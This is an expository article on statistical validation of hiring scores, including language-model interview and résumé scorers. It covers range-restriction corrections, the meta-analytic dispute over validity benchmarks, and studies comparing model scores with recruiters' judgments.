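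Estimating U from the hiring rate causes the opposite error. In this example, a 20% hiring rate gives an estimated U of 2.14, which turns .17 into .35. Sackett and colleagues' review of meta-analyses of hiring methods describes 174 US colleges that made offers to 62% of applicants on average. That rate would imply a U of 1.54 if the colleges had selected only on the SAT admissions test. The actual ratio of applicants' to enrolled students' standard deviations averaged 1.2, because the colleges considered more than the SAT and some applicants declined their offers.

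There is an accurate formula for indirect selection, but it needs the rating that decided who was hired:

R = (r + ac(V² − 1)) / √((1 + a²(V² − 1))(1 + c²(V² − 1)))

Here a is the correlation among hires between the interviewer's rating and the model's score, c is the correlation among hires between the interviewer's rating and performance, and V is the ratio of standard deviations for the interviewer's rating. In the example, a is .26, c is .20 and V is 2.14, and the formula gives .30. Many employers can't use this formula because nobody recorded a number that determined the hiring decision. Hunter and colleagues offer another method that needs only the score's reliability and its U. This method assumes that the employer's judgment picked up nothing relevant to performance beyond what the score measures, and it generally undercorrects when that is false. Researchers have long disputed how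 large the corrections should be in practice.

An employer can at least avoid direct restriction by collecting scores for a while without using them. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) describes a hiring platform in Mexico that does this when a new client joins. The client hires as usual, the new workers answer 42 questions from a WhatsApp chatbot, and the client records who is still employed after 90 days. The platform then fits a scorer, which is not a language model, to that client's data. In a sample of 8,119 workers at three large firms, each firm's scorer had at least an 85% chance of ranking a worker who stayed above one who left.

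That is very accurate, but the workers had already got through the firms' own hiring process, so the range was still indirectly restricted. They also answered after getting the job, whereas applicants have a reason to agree with, for example, a statement that they find it easy to follow instructions. The researchers have another 172,242 applications from after the firms began using the scores, but no retention outcomes for them, so they can't check whether the scores were as accurate for those applicants.

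### When the score is part of a sum

Range restriction is most misleading when the employer adds a score to another measure and hires the people with the highest totals. Suppose that among applicants, a model's scores correlate .20 with performance, a recruiter's ratings correlate .40, and the scores and ratings are uncorrelated. The employer adds them with equal weight and hires the top 20%. Among the hires, the recruiter's ratings correlate .23 with performance and the model's scores correlate −.05.

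The model's scores look worthless among the people hired because applicants were chosen on the sum of the model's score and a recruiter's rating. Anyone hired with a low model score must have a high recruiter's rating, and that rating is the better predictor. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated this kind of selection with two scores that correlated .50 among all applicants. Among the top half on the sum, the correlation was .05. When the two scores were uncorrelated among all applicants, the same selection produced a correlation of −.47.

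They found the same pattern in the records of 1,787 students who passed the entrance examination for medical and dental schools in Belgium. About 30% of candidates pass, based on a total score that includes a cognitive ability test. Among those admitted, ability correlated −.07 with grades in science courses. Because the researchers had the total scores that decided admission, they could apply the correction for indirect selection, which raised the correlation to .16.

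Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated admission to US graduate physics programmes. A test score and research experience each correlated .50 with later performance among all students, and the programmes admitted the top 23%. When the programmes weighted the two equally, the test's correlation among admitted students was .20. When they gave the test double weight, its correlation fell to .03 and the correlation for experience was .43. In practice, admitted students are divided between stronger and weaker programmes, so Small also split them into two halves and found that the test's correlation in the lower half was −.30.

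The coefficient among hires therefore depends partly on how much weight the employer already gives the score. If an employer relies heavily on a model, the model's scores may hardly predict performance among the people it hired. This may mean that the employer should give the model less weight, rather than that the model is useless. Conversely, Small argues that a strong correlation among the people selected may mean that the measure deserves more weight than it gets.

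### A test group more varied than the applicants

The opposite error occurs when researchers test a score on people who differ more than real applicants do. A vendor might validate a coding interview on a mix of professional engineers and first-year students. Almost any sensible score will separate the two groups, but that doesn't show it can distinguish among the engineers an employer has to choose from.

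The direct formula also applies here, with U below 1. If the scores in the vendor's test group have 1.5 times the standard deviation of the employer's applicants' scores, a correlation of .45 in the test group corresponds to about .32 among the applicants. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* also showed, with its constructed pairs, that language models are worse at telling similar candidates apart.

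A sample of the general workforce is usually a little too varied as well, because people tend to apply for jobs that suit them. Sackett and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Sackett and Ostgaard, which found that the standard deviation of test scores was about 10% smaller among applicants for a particular job than in the workforce as a whole. That difference would reduce a correlation of .30 to .27, a minor error compared with the one from testing on students.

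Leaving out average performers inflates the correlation in a similar way. If the true correlation is .30 and researchers compare only the top and bottom quarters on performance, they will find about .39. The VCBench test of startup founders has this weakness.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

Correcting for range restriction means guessing how people who were never hired would have performed. A more direct solution is to hire some applicants regardless of their scores. Schonemann and Heene propose testing a random sample of applicants, admitting everyone in it, and comparing their scores with their later results. They wonder why nobody seems to have tried this in the more than 70 years of the GRE, the US test for admission to graduate study.

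One likely reason is that employers get worse hires, on average, when they hire at random. If a score correlates .30 with performance and the employer normally hires the top 20% on it, the average hire performs .42 standard deviations better than the average applicant. The employer gives up that advantage with every random hire, and it needs about 85 of them to detect a correlation of .30. It also has to hire some people it expects to do badly, which is unacceptable in jobs where mistakes endanger others.

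In a cheaper version, the employer hires all the top scorers and runs a lottery among the rest. If one in ten of the lower scorers is hired, the researchers count each person hired this way ten times, to also represent the nine who weren't. The estimate is unbiased as long as everyone has some chance of being hired, but it is imprecise because it depends heavily on a few people.

Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off can expose contamination, and it can also recover missing outcomes. Suppose that applicants who score 70 or more normally get an interview, though recruiters sometimes make exceptions. Among those who score just above 70, 60% get an interview and 8% are hired. Among those just below, 10% get an interview and 2% are hired. Clearing the cut-off therefore leads to 50 extra interviews per 100 applicants, and those interviews lead to 6 extra hires. This means that 12%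 of the people who get an interview only because they cleared the cut-off are hired. If 25% of interviewees who score around 90 are hired, the score helps separate stronger from weaker candidates above the cut-off.

This comparison fails if applicants can raise their scores above the cut-off themselves, for example by rewriting a résumé until it passes. It also provides no evidence about people far below the cut-off. To learn about them, the employer has to lower the cut-off temporarily and see how the newly admitted people do.

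### Résumé screening at a large US firm

Li and colleagues used another source of variation, the differences in strictness between recruiters. They studied 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and about 10% of those interviewed were hired. The outcome was whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, which is known only for the roughly 5% who were interviewed.

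The researchers built a scorer from applicants' education, work history, demographics and similar facts. The scorer was a regression, but the same outcomes would be missing for a language model that scored these applications. They fitted it to the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, where it had an AUC of .64, and then had it choose interviewees from the 39,947 applicants who came later. For comparison, they fitted a second model to the recruiters' own decisions, which gave every applicant a "human score" showing how likely a recruiter was to interview them.

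They first compared the scores among people whom the company had interviewed, using each score to select half of them. Of those selected only by the scorer, 17% were hired, compared with 7% of those selected only by the human score. Human scores had almost no relationship with hiring, or a slightly negative one. Range restriction would produce this result even if recruiters chose well, because every interviewee had already impressed a recruiter, and those with low human scores probably had something in their résumés that the data didn't capture.

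The second method estimated outcomes for all the applicants the scorer would have picked. If the company interviews 5% of applicants with a certain background, each one it interviews counts twenty times. By this estimate, 32% of the scorer's picks would be hired, compared with 10% of the recruiters' picks. The method assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded background, recruiters don't systematically interview the better ones. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that wasn't in the data. But recruiters did see, for example, the name of an applicant's university, while the data had only its rank.

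The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Strict recruiters' interviewees were no more likely to be hired than lenient recruiters' interviewees. This supports the assumption behind the second method, because the strict recruiters should have ended up with better interviewees if recruiters were good at spotting quality.

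Li and colleagues also used differences in recruiters' leniency to estimate outcomes for borderline applicants. Suppose two recruiters screen similar groups of 1,000 applicants. The strict one interviews 50, of whom 6 are hired, and the lenient one interviews 80, of whom 8 are hired. The 30 extra interviews led to 2 extra hires, a success rate of about 7%. This works only if the lenient recruiter would also have interviewed everyone the strict one did. Li and colleagues found that strict and lenient recruiters ranked applicants similarly, which is consistent with that assumption.

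Borderline applicants with above-median scores were hired 8.5% of the time, against 5.6% for those below the median. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Like the other two methods, the third favours the scorer, but it adds little evidence. It also covers a different group from the second method, which looks at the scorer's top picks.

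Missing outcomes can also lead to more missing outcomes. A scorer fitted to past interviewees has little data on the kinds of people recruiters seldom interviewed, so it may keep selecting few of them. The basic scorer would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees from 9.4% to 4.2%. The researchers also tested a version that added a bonus for applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in the data, because interviewing them provides more new information. That version would have raised the share to 24.3%, and an estimated 27% of the applicants it picked would have been hired.

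Past discrimination can lead a scorer to favor the group that was discriminated against. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) explains that a manager who is biased against Black applicants holds them to a higher standard. Those hired then perform better than white colleagues with similar records, so a scorer fitted to the hires' performance will overestimate other Black applicants. Li and colleagues' basic scorer chose fewer Black applicants, but it predicted hiring decisions rather than performance, and those decisions may reflect managers' biases.

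Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the earlier period had job performance ratings. In the 180 cases that the researchers could analyse, people with higher human scores were less likely to get the top rating. Scores from a version of the scorer fitted to job offers were positively related to top ratings, but scores from the version fitted to hires were not significantly related to them. Li and colleagues warn that selection may strongly affect these results. Applicants whom recruiters were unlikely to interview had to do unusually well in later interviews to get the job, so the negative relationship could appear even if recruiters judged applicants well. The same selection probably weakened the scorer's positive relationship with performance.

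## Meta-analyses and the dispute over corrections

Most validity studies are too small to settle much, so researchers pool them in meta-analyses and use the averages as benchmarks for new methods. For example, a vendor might claim that its language model predicts job performance better than a structured interview, in which interviewers ask every applicant the same job-related questions and rate the answers on a fixed scale. The figure for the interview will usually come from a meta-analysis. The best-known averages have fallen considerably since 2022, and psychologists still disagree about how far they should have fallen.

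### How a meta-analysis reaches its figure

In a meta-analysis, researchers collect studies that report the same kind of correlation, such as that between ability test scores and job performance, and average the correlations, weighting each by the number of people in the study. For example, three studies of 60, 140 and 300 people with correlations of .35, .10 and .22 have a weighted average of .20.

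They then estimate how much of the spread between studies is chance. If r̄ is the average correlation and n̄ the average number of people per study, sampling error alone produces a variance of about

(1 − r̄²)² / (n̄ − 1)

If the studies in a meta-analysis have an average of 100 people and an average correlation of .25, chance alone gives their correlations a standard deviation of about .09. If the observed standard deviation is .15, the part that chance doesn't explain is √(.15² − .09²), or .12. This residual standard deviation estimates how much a method's validity differs between jobs and employers.

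The last step is to correct the average for unreliable performance ratings and for range restriction. Ideally, researchers would correct each study with its own figures before averaging, but few studies report them. Meta-analysts therefore average the reliabilities and the values of U (the applicants' standard deviation divided by the hires') from the studies that report them, and apply those averages to the rest. This works only if the studies that report the figures resemble those that don't.

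Sackett and colleagues give the example of a British meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests in which the average observed correlation was .22. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to .31, and applying an average U of 1.67 raised it to .48, so more than half of the final figure came from the corrections. An actual U can be calculated only from a study that tested applicants, but an estimated 80% to 85% of the studies had tested current employees.

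### How .51 became .31

The traditional benchmarks come from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of 19 hiring methods. It gave a validity of .51 for both structured interviews and tests of general mental ability, the broad capacity to learn, reason and solve unfamiliar problems. It listed only corrected figures, so readers couldn't see how much the corrections had contributed.

The .51 for ability tests goes back to Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test. About 80% of the studies were concurrent, and none supplied the standard deviation of applicants' scores. Hunter instead used the standard deviation for employees pooled across all the jobs. The standard deviation within a typical job was .67 times as large, which gave a U of 1.5. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences objected in 1989 that the pooled group resembles the national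 workforce more than the applicants for any one job.

Sackett and colleagues accept the range restriction formulas but object to the way meta-analysts used them. Hiring on a test greatly narrows the range of its scores. But in a concurrent study, the employer almost always hired people on something else, such as an interview, which narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that it correlates with the test. The strongest correlations the researchers could find between different kinds of hiring method were about .50. If an employer hires the top 30% on a measure that correlates .50 with the test, the standard deviation of the test scores falls by only about 10%. For it to fall to .67 of its original value, employers would have to hire a tiny share of applicants on a measure that correlates about .90 with the test. In a later set of 264 studies of the same test battery, U, the ratio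 of the unrestricted to the restricted standard deviation, was only 1.06.

Some meta-analysts had no usable U values, so they assumed them. An analysis of job knowledge tests used values that other researchers had published to illustrate the method and that had no empirical basis. An analysis of interviews assumed that employers in the concurrent studies had hired 5% of applicants, although the U from its own predictive studies implied about 50%.

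Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the range restriction correction wherever they saw no credible basis for it. The article published by SIOP sums up the principle as "when in doubt, don't correct". The table gives their results for ten methods. The last column shows the validity each method should exceed in about 90% of settings.

| Method | Average observed correlation | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
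|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .32 | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge tests | .31 | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Life-history questionnaires, scoring fitted to outcomes | .30 | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work sample tests | .26 | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .24 | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Integrity tests | .18 | .41 | .31 | .05 |
| Assessment centres | .20 | .37 | .29 | .17 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaires | .16 | .31 | .19 | .02 |
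| Unstructured interviews | .13 | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .06 | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

Structured interviews ranked first because they already had the highest observed correlations, and Sackett and colleagues corrected both interviews and ability tests only for unreliable ratings. The estimate for interviews also fell less than the estimate for ability tests. The old interview estimate of .51 matches the corrected figure from a 1994 meta-analysis with an observed average of .28. Sackett and colleagues added a 2014 meta-analysis with an observed average of .35, which offset part of the drop from removing the correction for range restriction.

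The lead of structured interviews is small and not very secure. Job knowledge tests and life-history questionnaires have almost the same observed averages. The interview figure is based on about 7,900 people, compared with nearly 89,000 for ability tests. The two meta-analyses may both have counted some of those 7,900. The validity of structured interviews also varies a lot, and it should fall below .18 in about one setting in ten.

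In a 2023 follow-up article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues note that the best hiring methods tend to sample the job itself, while tests of general traits do less well. If that is why the interviews predict performance well, the accuracy of a language model that scores them will depend heavily on whether the questions are about the job. The researchers also found that the revision matters less to an employer that combines methods. Across every possible combination of five common methods, from one alone to all five, the average validity was .47 with the new figures and .51 with the old ones.

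The revision also affects a trade-off between validity and diversity. The average gap between Black and White candidates is .79 standard deviations on ability tests and .23 on structured interviews. Employers who believed ability tests predicted as well as any other method had a strong reason to accept the larger gap. That reason is weaker if structured interviews predict better.

### The defence of larger corrections

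Before 2022, the leading argument was that the corrections were too small. Meta-analysts had been using the formula for direct selection in studies where the selection was indirect, and Hunter, Schmidt and Le estimated that this had made estimates of the correlation between mental ability and job performance about 25% too low. Their method relies on the fact that random error in test scores doesn't shrink when an employer hires on something else. If the observed standard deviation has fallen by a third, that of the error-free scores must have fallen further, by about 45% when the test has a reliability of .80. The method works out the correlation for error-free scores, corrects it for the larger fall and then puts the test's error back. The reasoning is sound, but the method amplifies any mistake in U.

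Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, set out conditions under which range restriction substantially affects concurrent studies. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* cites their results as evidence against the claim that indirect selection usually leaves the standard deviation at 90% or more of its original value. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023) defends the corrections with data from concurrent studies. Other critics object that Sackett and colleagues did not account for job complexity. Ability tests have traditionally predicted performance better in complex jobs, so an average based largely on simpler jobs would understate their value for hiring engineers or managers.

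*Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, the reply to Oh and colleagues, says that Sackett's team supports correcting concurrent studies when the necessary information exists. However, the original studies seldom record how the employer hired their participants. In the 2023 article, Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can have a large effect if the original hiring measure correlated more than .70 with the test and the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer. They consider it implausible that the average study met these conditions.

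Sackett and colleagues may be too confident, because the .50 ceiling applies to single methods and employers combine several. If an employer adds up three measures that each correlate .50 with an ability test and .30 with one another, the total correlates .68 with the test, close to the level at which Sackett and colleagues agree that the effect matters. They calculate that hiring the top 10% on a measure that correlates .70 with the test would raise the corrected validity of ability tests from .31 to .39. Getting back to about .50 requires assuming that employers hired the top 1% on a measure that correlated .90 with the test.

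Validity can also fall a lot when the standard deviation falls only a little, because the employer's original hiring measure may itself predict performance. In the earlier example of hiring on an interviewer's rating, the standard deviation of the model's scores fell by only 10%, but their correlation with performance fell from .30 to .17. Sackett and colleagues give .34 as roughly the highest plausible figure for ability tests under indirect range restriction, but their method doesn't account for this effect, so the true value for the older studies could be somewhat higher. I would not go back to .51, though, because this evidence doesn't support a U of 1.5 for the typical concurrent study.

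### Studies from this century

The data behind the old benchmarks are more than 50 years old. Sackett and other colleagues pooled only studies from this century in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023). Across 153 samples with 40,740 people, ability tests had an average observed correlation of .16 with overall job performance. Correcting for unreliable ratings, and for range restriction in the predictive studies, raised the average to .22, with a residual standard deviation of .11. The corrected validity should therefore lie between .08 and .36 in about 80% of settings.

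The 2022 drop from .51 to .31 came largely from removing corrections, but the later drop from .31 to .22 came from the raw data, where the average correlation fell from .24 to .16. Even if the earlier corrections were justified, the lower raw correlation still needs an explanation.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, identify another source of overcorrection, the use of national norms instead of the recent spread of scores in the local applicant pool. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population, 12 among the applicants for a job and 10.8 among the people hired. National norms give a U of 1.39, and the applicant pool gives 1.11. If the correlation among the hires is .32 after the correction for unreliable ratings, correcting for range restriction raises it to .42 with national norms and .35 with the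 applicant pool.

Their study also covers credentialism, the growing reliance on degrees and other formal qualifications. If nearly everyone who applies for a job has the same kind of degree, the applicants differ less in ability than the public does, and a test predicts their performance less well. The low validity is then accurate for today's applicants, and a correction that raised it would mislead the employer. According to Progress Focused's *Strong decrease in predictive validity of IQ tests for work performance* (2024), Steel and Fariborzi's estimate goes as low as .16.

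The largest synthesis so far, published in the *Journal of Business and Psychology* in 2026, combined more than 200 contemporary samples with over 109,000 workers, according to Dolan (2026), in *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed*. It also found lower predictive power than the textbook benchmark, at less than half of it, or below about .26 if the benchmark is .51. The synthesis has more than twice as many people as the 2023 one, but the two probably share many samples, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation. Its researchers advise employers to use a broader mix of assessments rather than an ability test alone.

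Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argue for continuing to use the tests in hiring and admissions. The group includes Oh, along with Viswesvaran and Ones, who helped produce the traditional estimate of .52 for the reliability of supervisors' ratings. A lower validity doesn't by itself refute their argument. If an employer hires the top 20% on a test, the average hire performs .71 standard deviations above the average applicant when the validity is .51, and .31 above when it is .22. The smaller gain can still justify using a test that is cheap to run.

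### One coefficient under different assumptions

The table applies each set of assumptions to two observed correlations. One is .25, the average in the early studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, and the other is .16, the average from this century.

| Assumptions | Observed .25 becomes | Observed .16 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | .25 | .16 |
| Ratings have a reliability of .60 | .32 | .21 |
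| Ratings have a reliability of .52 | .35 | .22 |
| Reliability .60, and U of 1.5 for the 20% of studies that are predictive | .35 | .23 |
| Reliability .60, and U of 1.5 for all studies, direct formula | .46 | .30 |
| Reliability .60, and U of 1.5 for all studies, Hunter and colleagues' method | .59 | .42 |

Using .52 or .60 for the reliability of the ratings makes little difference. Applying the U of 1.5 to all the studies, instead of only the predictive ones, changes the result a lot, especially with the method for indirect selection. The dispute is therefore mostly about how the employers in the concurrent studies chose their staff, which few of those studies recorded. The defenders also cannot recover .51 from the newer data, where .16 rises only to .42 even in the most generous row.

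### Comparing a model with a benchmark

Comparisons between a language model and these benchmarks should use observed correlations for both, or correlations corrected in the same way. Amazon's audio simulation looks better or worse than unstructured interviews depending on the corrections. The model's scores had an observed correlation of .12 with managers' ratings, which the researchers' corrections for unreliability and range restriction raised to .23. That is higher than the revised .19 for unstructured interviews, but the .19 includes no range restriction correction and mostly assumes a higher reliability for the ratings. With a reliability of .60 and no range restriction correction, the simulation's figure is .15, slightly below .19. The observed correlations, .12 for the simulation and .13 for the interviews, are practically the same.

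The opposite mistake makes a model look worse than it is. If a vendor's interview-scoring model has an observed correlation of .25, a critic could compare it with the old corrected estimate of .51 for structured interviews and conclude that the model is half as good. A like-for-like comparison is .25 for the model with .32 for interviews if both are observed, or .32 with .42 if both are corrected. The model still does worse, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size in a study of 100 people.

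A fair comparison also accounts for how much results vary between studies. A single study in which a model reaches a corrected correlation of .45 doesn't show that the model predicts better than structured interviews, because many individual interview studies find correlations that high or higher. A study is more informative if it scores the same people with both methods and tests both against the same outcome. Unreliable outcome ratings then weaken both correlations by the same proportion, so correcting for this can't change which method predicts better. Range restriction can still change which one appears better if the employer hired on one of the scores and not the other.

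A validation report should therefore give the observed correlation, the number of people behind it, whether the study tested applicants or employees, and the corrected correlation with the reliability and U used to calculate it. Employers that use language models can supply U more easily than the researchers whose studies the meta-analyses include. The model usually scores everyone who applies, so an employer that keeps the scores of the people it rejects can calculate the applicants' standard deviation from its own records.

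## Following up all applicants, hired or not

If an employer keeps the scores of all its applicants, including those it rejects, researchers can later look up an outcome that is measurable whether or not the employer hired them, such as whether they found a job. Nobody's outcome is missing because of a low score, so the correlation between scores and outcomes needs no correction for the employer's selection.

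Following up all applicants rules out performance in the advertised job as the outcome, because most of them never did that job. The employer's own hires can also contaminate the outcome. Suppose a score is worthless, 40% of applicants would find a new job anyway, and the employer hires the top 5% on the score. Everyone in that 5% now has a new job, so the score correlates .125 with having one. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the scores out of the hiring decision or leaving the hires out of the analysis. The contamination hardly matters if the employer hires only a handful of people from thousands of applicants.

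### Interviews scored by a model and by recruiters

Avery and colleagues used this design with applicants for programmer, web designer and content creator jobs in the US tech sector. They advertised the jobs on behalf of an organisation from April 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They invited 2,535 randomly chosen applicants to record answers of up to two minutes each to five questions on a commercial interview platform. The questions were about past behaviour, such as a time when the applicant felt overwhelmed, and did not test programming or design. The main sample is 1,019 people who completed the interview.

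The platform's trained scorer rated the transcripts from 0 to 5. It uses numerical features from RoBERTa and a record of which words the applicant said. For example, saying "team" raises the score for teamwork. A ridge regression, a weighted sum fitted to keep any single weight from becoming very large, combines these inputs into a score that imitates the vendor's expert raters.

Four professional recruiters scored the same interviews on the same scale, from the video or audio recordings. They did not know that a model was also scoring the interviews or that their scores were for research. At least one recruiter, chosen at random, scored each interview. All four scored 100 of the interviews, and the correlation between recruiters on those was .66. The model's scores correlated .43 with the recruiters' scores. A separate commercial tool scored each applicant's résumé against the job description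 from 0 to 100.

About a year after the applications, the researchers found LinkedIn profiles for around 80% of the applicants. They recorded whether each person had a new employer or job title, and whether people who had been unemployed now had a job. They also graded each person's latest job title from 1 (intern) to 11 (chief executive) and counted 7 or above as senior.

### What the scores predicted

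Applicants whose model scores were one standard deviation above average were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role than applicants with average scores. For the recruiters' scores, the difference was 3.9 points. Overall, 44% of applicants had a new job or role, so this yes/no outcome has a standard deviation of about .50. Dividing .072 and .039 by .50 gives correlations of about .14 and .08. Taking the square root of each regression's R² gives the same values.

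| Outcome | Model | Recruiters | Résumé tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 points (r = .14) | +3.9 points (r = .08) | +5.4 points (r = .11) |
| Unemployed people who found work | +7.9 points (r = .16) | +1.2 points (r = .02) | +4.9 points (r = .10) |
| Senior job title | +6.1 points (r = .12) | −1.2 points (r = −.02) | −0.1 points (r = .00) |

The model's figures come from 799 people for a new job, 292 for finding work and 582 for seniority. The résumé figures cover people who completed the recorded interview.

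All these correlations are small. For a new job, the model's AUC is about .58 and the recruiters' is about .54, if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. The model's correlation of .14 has a 95% interval of .07 to .21, so the model almost certainly has some validity. The recruiters' interval is .01 to .15.

The recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the predictions from the model's scores. In a regression predicting a new job from both, the coefficient was 6.8 points for the model's scores and 0.9 for the recruiters'. The partial correlation between the model's scores and the outcome, holding the recruiters' scores constant, is about .12, so where the model's scores differed from the recruiters', they improved the prediction on balance. Adding the model's score to the recruiters' scores and the résumé score raised the multiple correlation with a new job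 from .13 to .17.

Avery and colleagues say that the model's scores are generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' or the résumé tool's. But for a new job, they are only 1.8 times as predictive as the recruiters' scores and about 1.3 times as predictive as the résumé tool's. The paper's text gives a larger coefficient for the model, .095, but this appears to be the effect of one point on the 0-to-5 scale. The standard deviation was roughly 0.75 points for the model's scores and about 1 point for the recruiters', so comparing effects per point overstates the model's advantage over the recruiters.

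The model and the recruiters also preferred different people. Men made up 48% of the model's top quarter and 63% of the recruiters', while Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants made up 37% of the model's and 30% of the recruiters'. The researchers found no significant difference in how well the scores predicted a new job for men and women or for different ethnic groups, but this is weak evidence of equal validity. Each additional point on the model's scale went with an increase in the chance of a new job of 11.5 percentage points among White and Asian applicants and 6.1 among the others, and the sample is too small to tell whether that gap is real.

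### How a model of raters can beat a rater

In the assessment-centre study, software fitted to human ratings also predicted performance better than human assessors did, probably because it learned the assessors' shared standard without their individual errors. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) found the same thing with much simpler models. Goldberg reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality test to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses, and then checked both the psychologist and the formula against the diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated for 86% of the psychologists.

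An equation that Goldberg took from earlier research explains why. It splits a judge's validity into two parts:

judge's validity = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them. Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the same information. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between their errors, so it measures any insight that a weighted sum can't capture.

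The validity of the formula fitted to the judge is G × Rₑ. For the typical psychologist, G was .68, Rₑ was .46, Rₛ was .77 and C was .08. The formula's validity was therefore .68 × .46, or .31. The psychologist's was .31 × .77, or .24, plus about .05 for insight. The formula loses the .05 but gains .07 by being consistent. If C had been about .13 or more, the psychologist's validity would have been higher than the formula's.

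Averaging several judges also reduces inconsistency. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a validity of .35, compared with .28 for the typical psychologist. A formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at .33. Pooling the judges worked better than modelling one of them, but it required all 29 to rate every patient.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether formulas fitted to judges succeed because they capture the judges' expertise. He and a colleague compared them with formulas whose weights were random, except that each had the sensible sign. The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

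| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades (judges at Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades (judges at Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

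Random weights predicted about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights predicted better in every study. So the judges helped by knowing which information to look at and whether it should raise or lower the prediction, but their views on how much each item should count added little. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

The interview scorer builds on these formulas, since its last step is a weighted sum fitted to raters' judgments. For the older formulas, people had already turned the evidence into a few numbers, but the scorer has to extract its own numbers from speech. Dawes's result suggests comparing the scorer with a very crude measure, such as the length of the answers, but Avery and colleagues report no such comparison.

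A formula also can't correct errors that all the judges share, and Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that it will copy them. This may be one reason, along with range restriction, why the model that Li and colleagues fitted to recruiters' past choices didn't predict who would be hired.

In Avery and colleagues' study, random error in the recruiters' scores explains only part of the model's advantage. If one recruiter's scores have a reliability of .66, removing all the random error would raise their correlation with a new job from .08 to .08/√.66, or a little under .10, while the model's correlation was .14. The .66 doesn't reflect differences in strictness, because the correlation between two recruiters doesn't change if one always scores a point lower. Most applicants had one randomly assigned recruiter, so some would have received lower scores only because their recruiter was strict. But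 even a reliability of .50 would raise the correlation only to .11.

The correlation of .43 with the recruiters also shows that the model isn't just making their judgments with less noise. A model that had perfectly learned these recruiters' shared standard would correlate about .81 with one recruiter. The vendor's raters were different people, who held regular discussions to keep their ratings consistent. The model also scored only the words, while the recruiters heard the voice and sometimes saw the face. Either difference, or chance, could explain the rest of the advantage.

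### Anchoring, time of day and bunched scores

Avery and colleagues tested three explanations for the recruiters' weaker predictions. One was anchoring, where the first answer influences the scores for later ones. The recruiters' scores for the first question correlated above .80 with their scores for each of the others, while the model's correlated between .49 and .56. Each additional question improved the model's prediction of a new job, but the questions after the first hardly improved the recruiters' predictions.

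This is what one would expect from averaging, because the recruiters' five scores in effect measured the same thing. If five scores are equally valid and correlate .83 with one another, their average is only 8% more valid than a single score. If they correlate .52, the average is 27% more valid.

However, the evidence doesn't show that the first answer caused the problem. The recruiters' scores for the later questions correlated just as strongly with one another (above .83) as with their scores for the first. A general impression of the person, formed at any point from their voice or manner, would produce the same pattern. Researchers could separate these two explanations by playing the answers to recruiters in random order. An employer can guard against both effects by giving each answer to a different recruiter.

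The evidence on time of day is more convincing, because the recruiters scored the interviews in random order. Their scores started low in the late morning, rose around midday and rose again in the evening. The model's scores for the same interviews did not vary with the hour at which the recruiter scored them, which shows that better candidates weren't concentrated in the evening. This isn't evidence that the model scores consistently through a working day, because its scores had nothing to do with the recruiters' timetable. The recruiters' scores also became less predictive as the day went on. The study covered only four recruiters over 15 days, so the exact pattern may not recur elsewhere.

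The third explanation is that recruiters compress their ratings. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4. The problem was that so many candidates tied on the same high score that the cut-offs for the top 10% and the top 25% were identical, which left an employer with no way to choose within the top quarter. The narrow range itself wasn't the problem, because the recruiters' scores were more spread out in points than the model's, and squeezing scores evenly into a narrower range doesn't change their correlation with anything. The researchers found that recruiters who used more of the scale predicted outcomes better, but they warn that four recruiters are too few to establish this.

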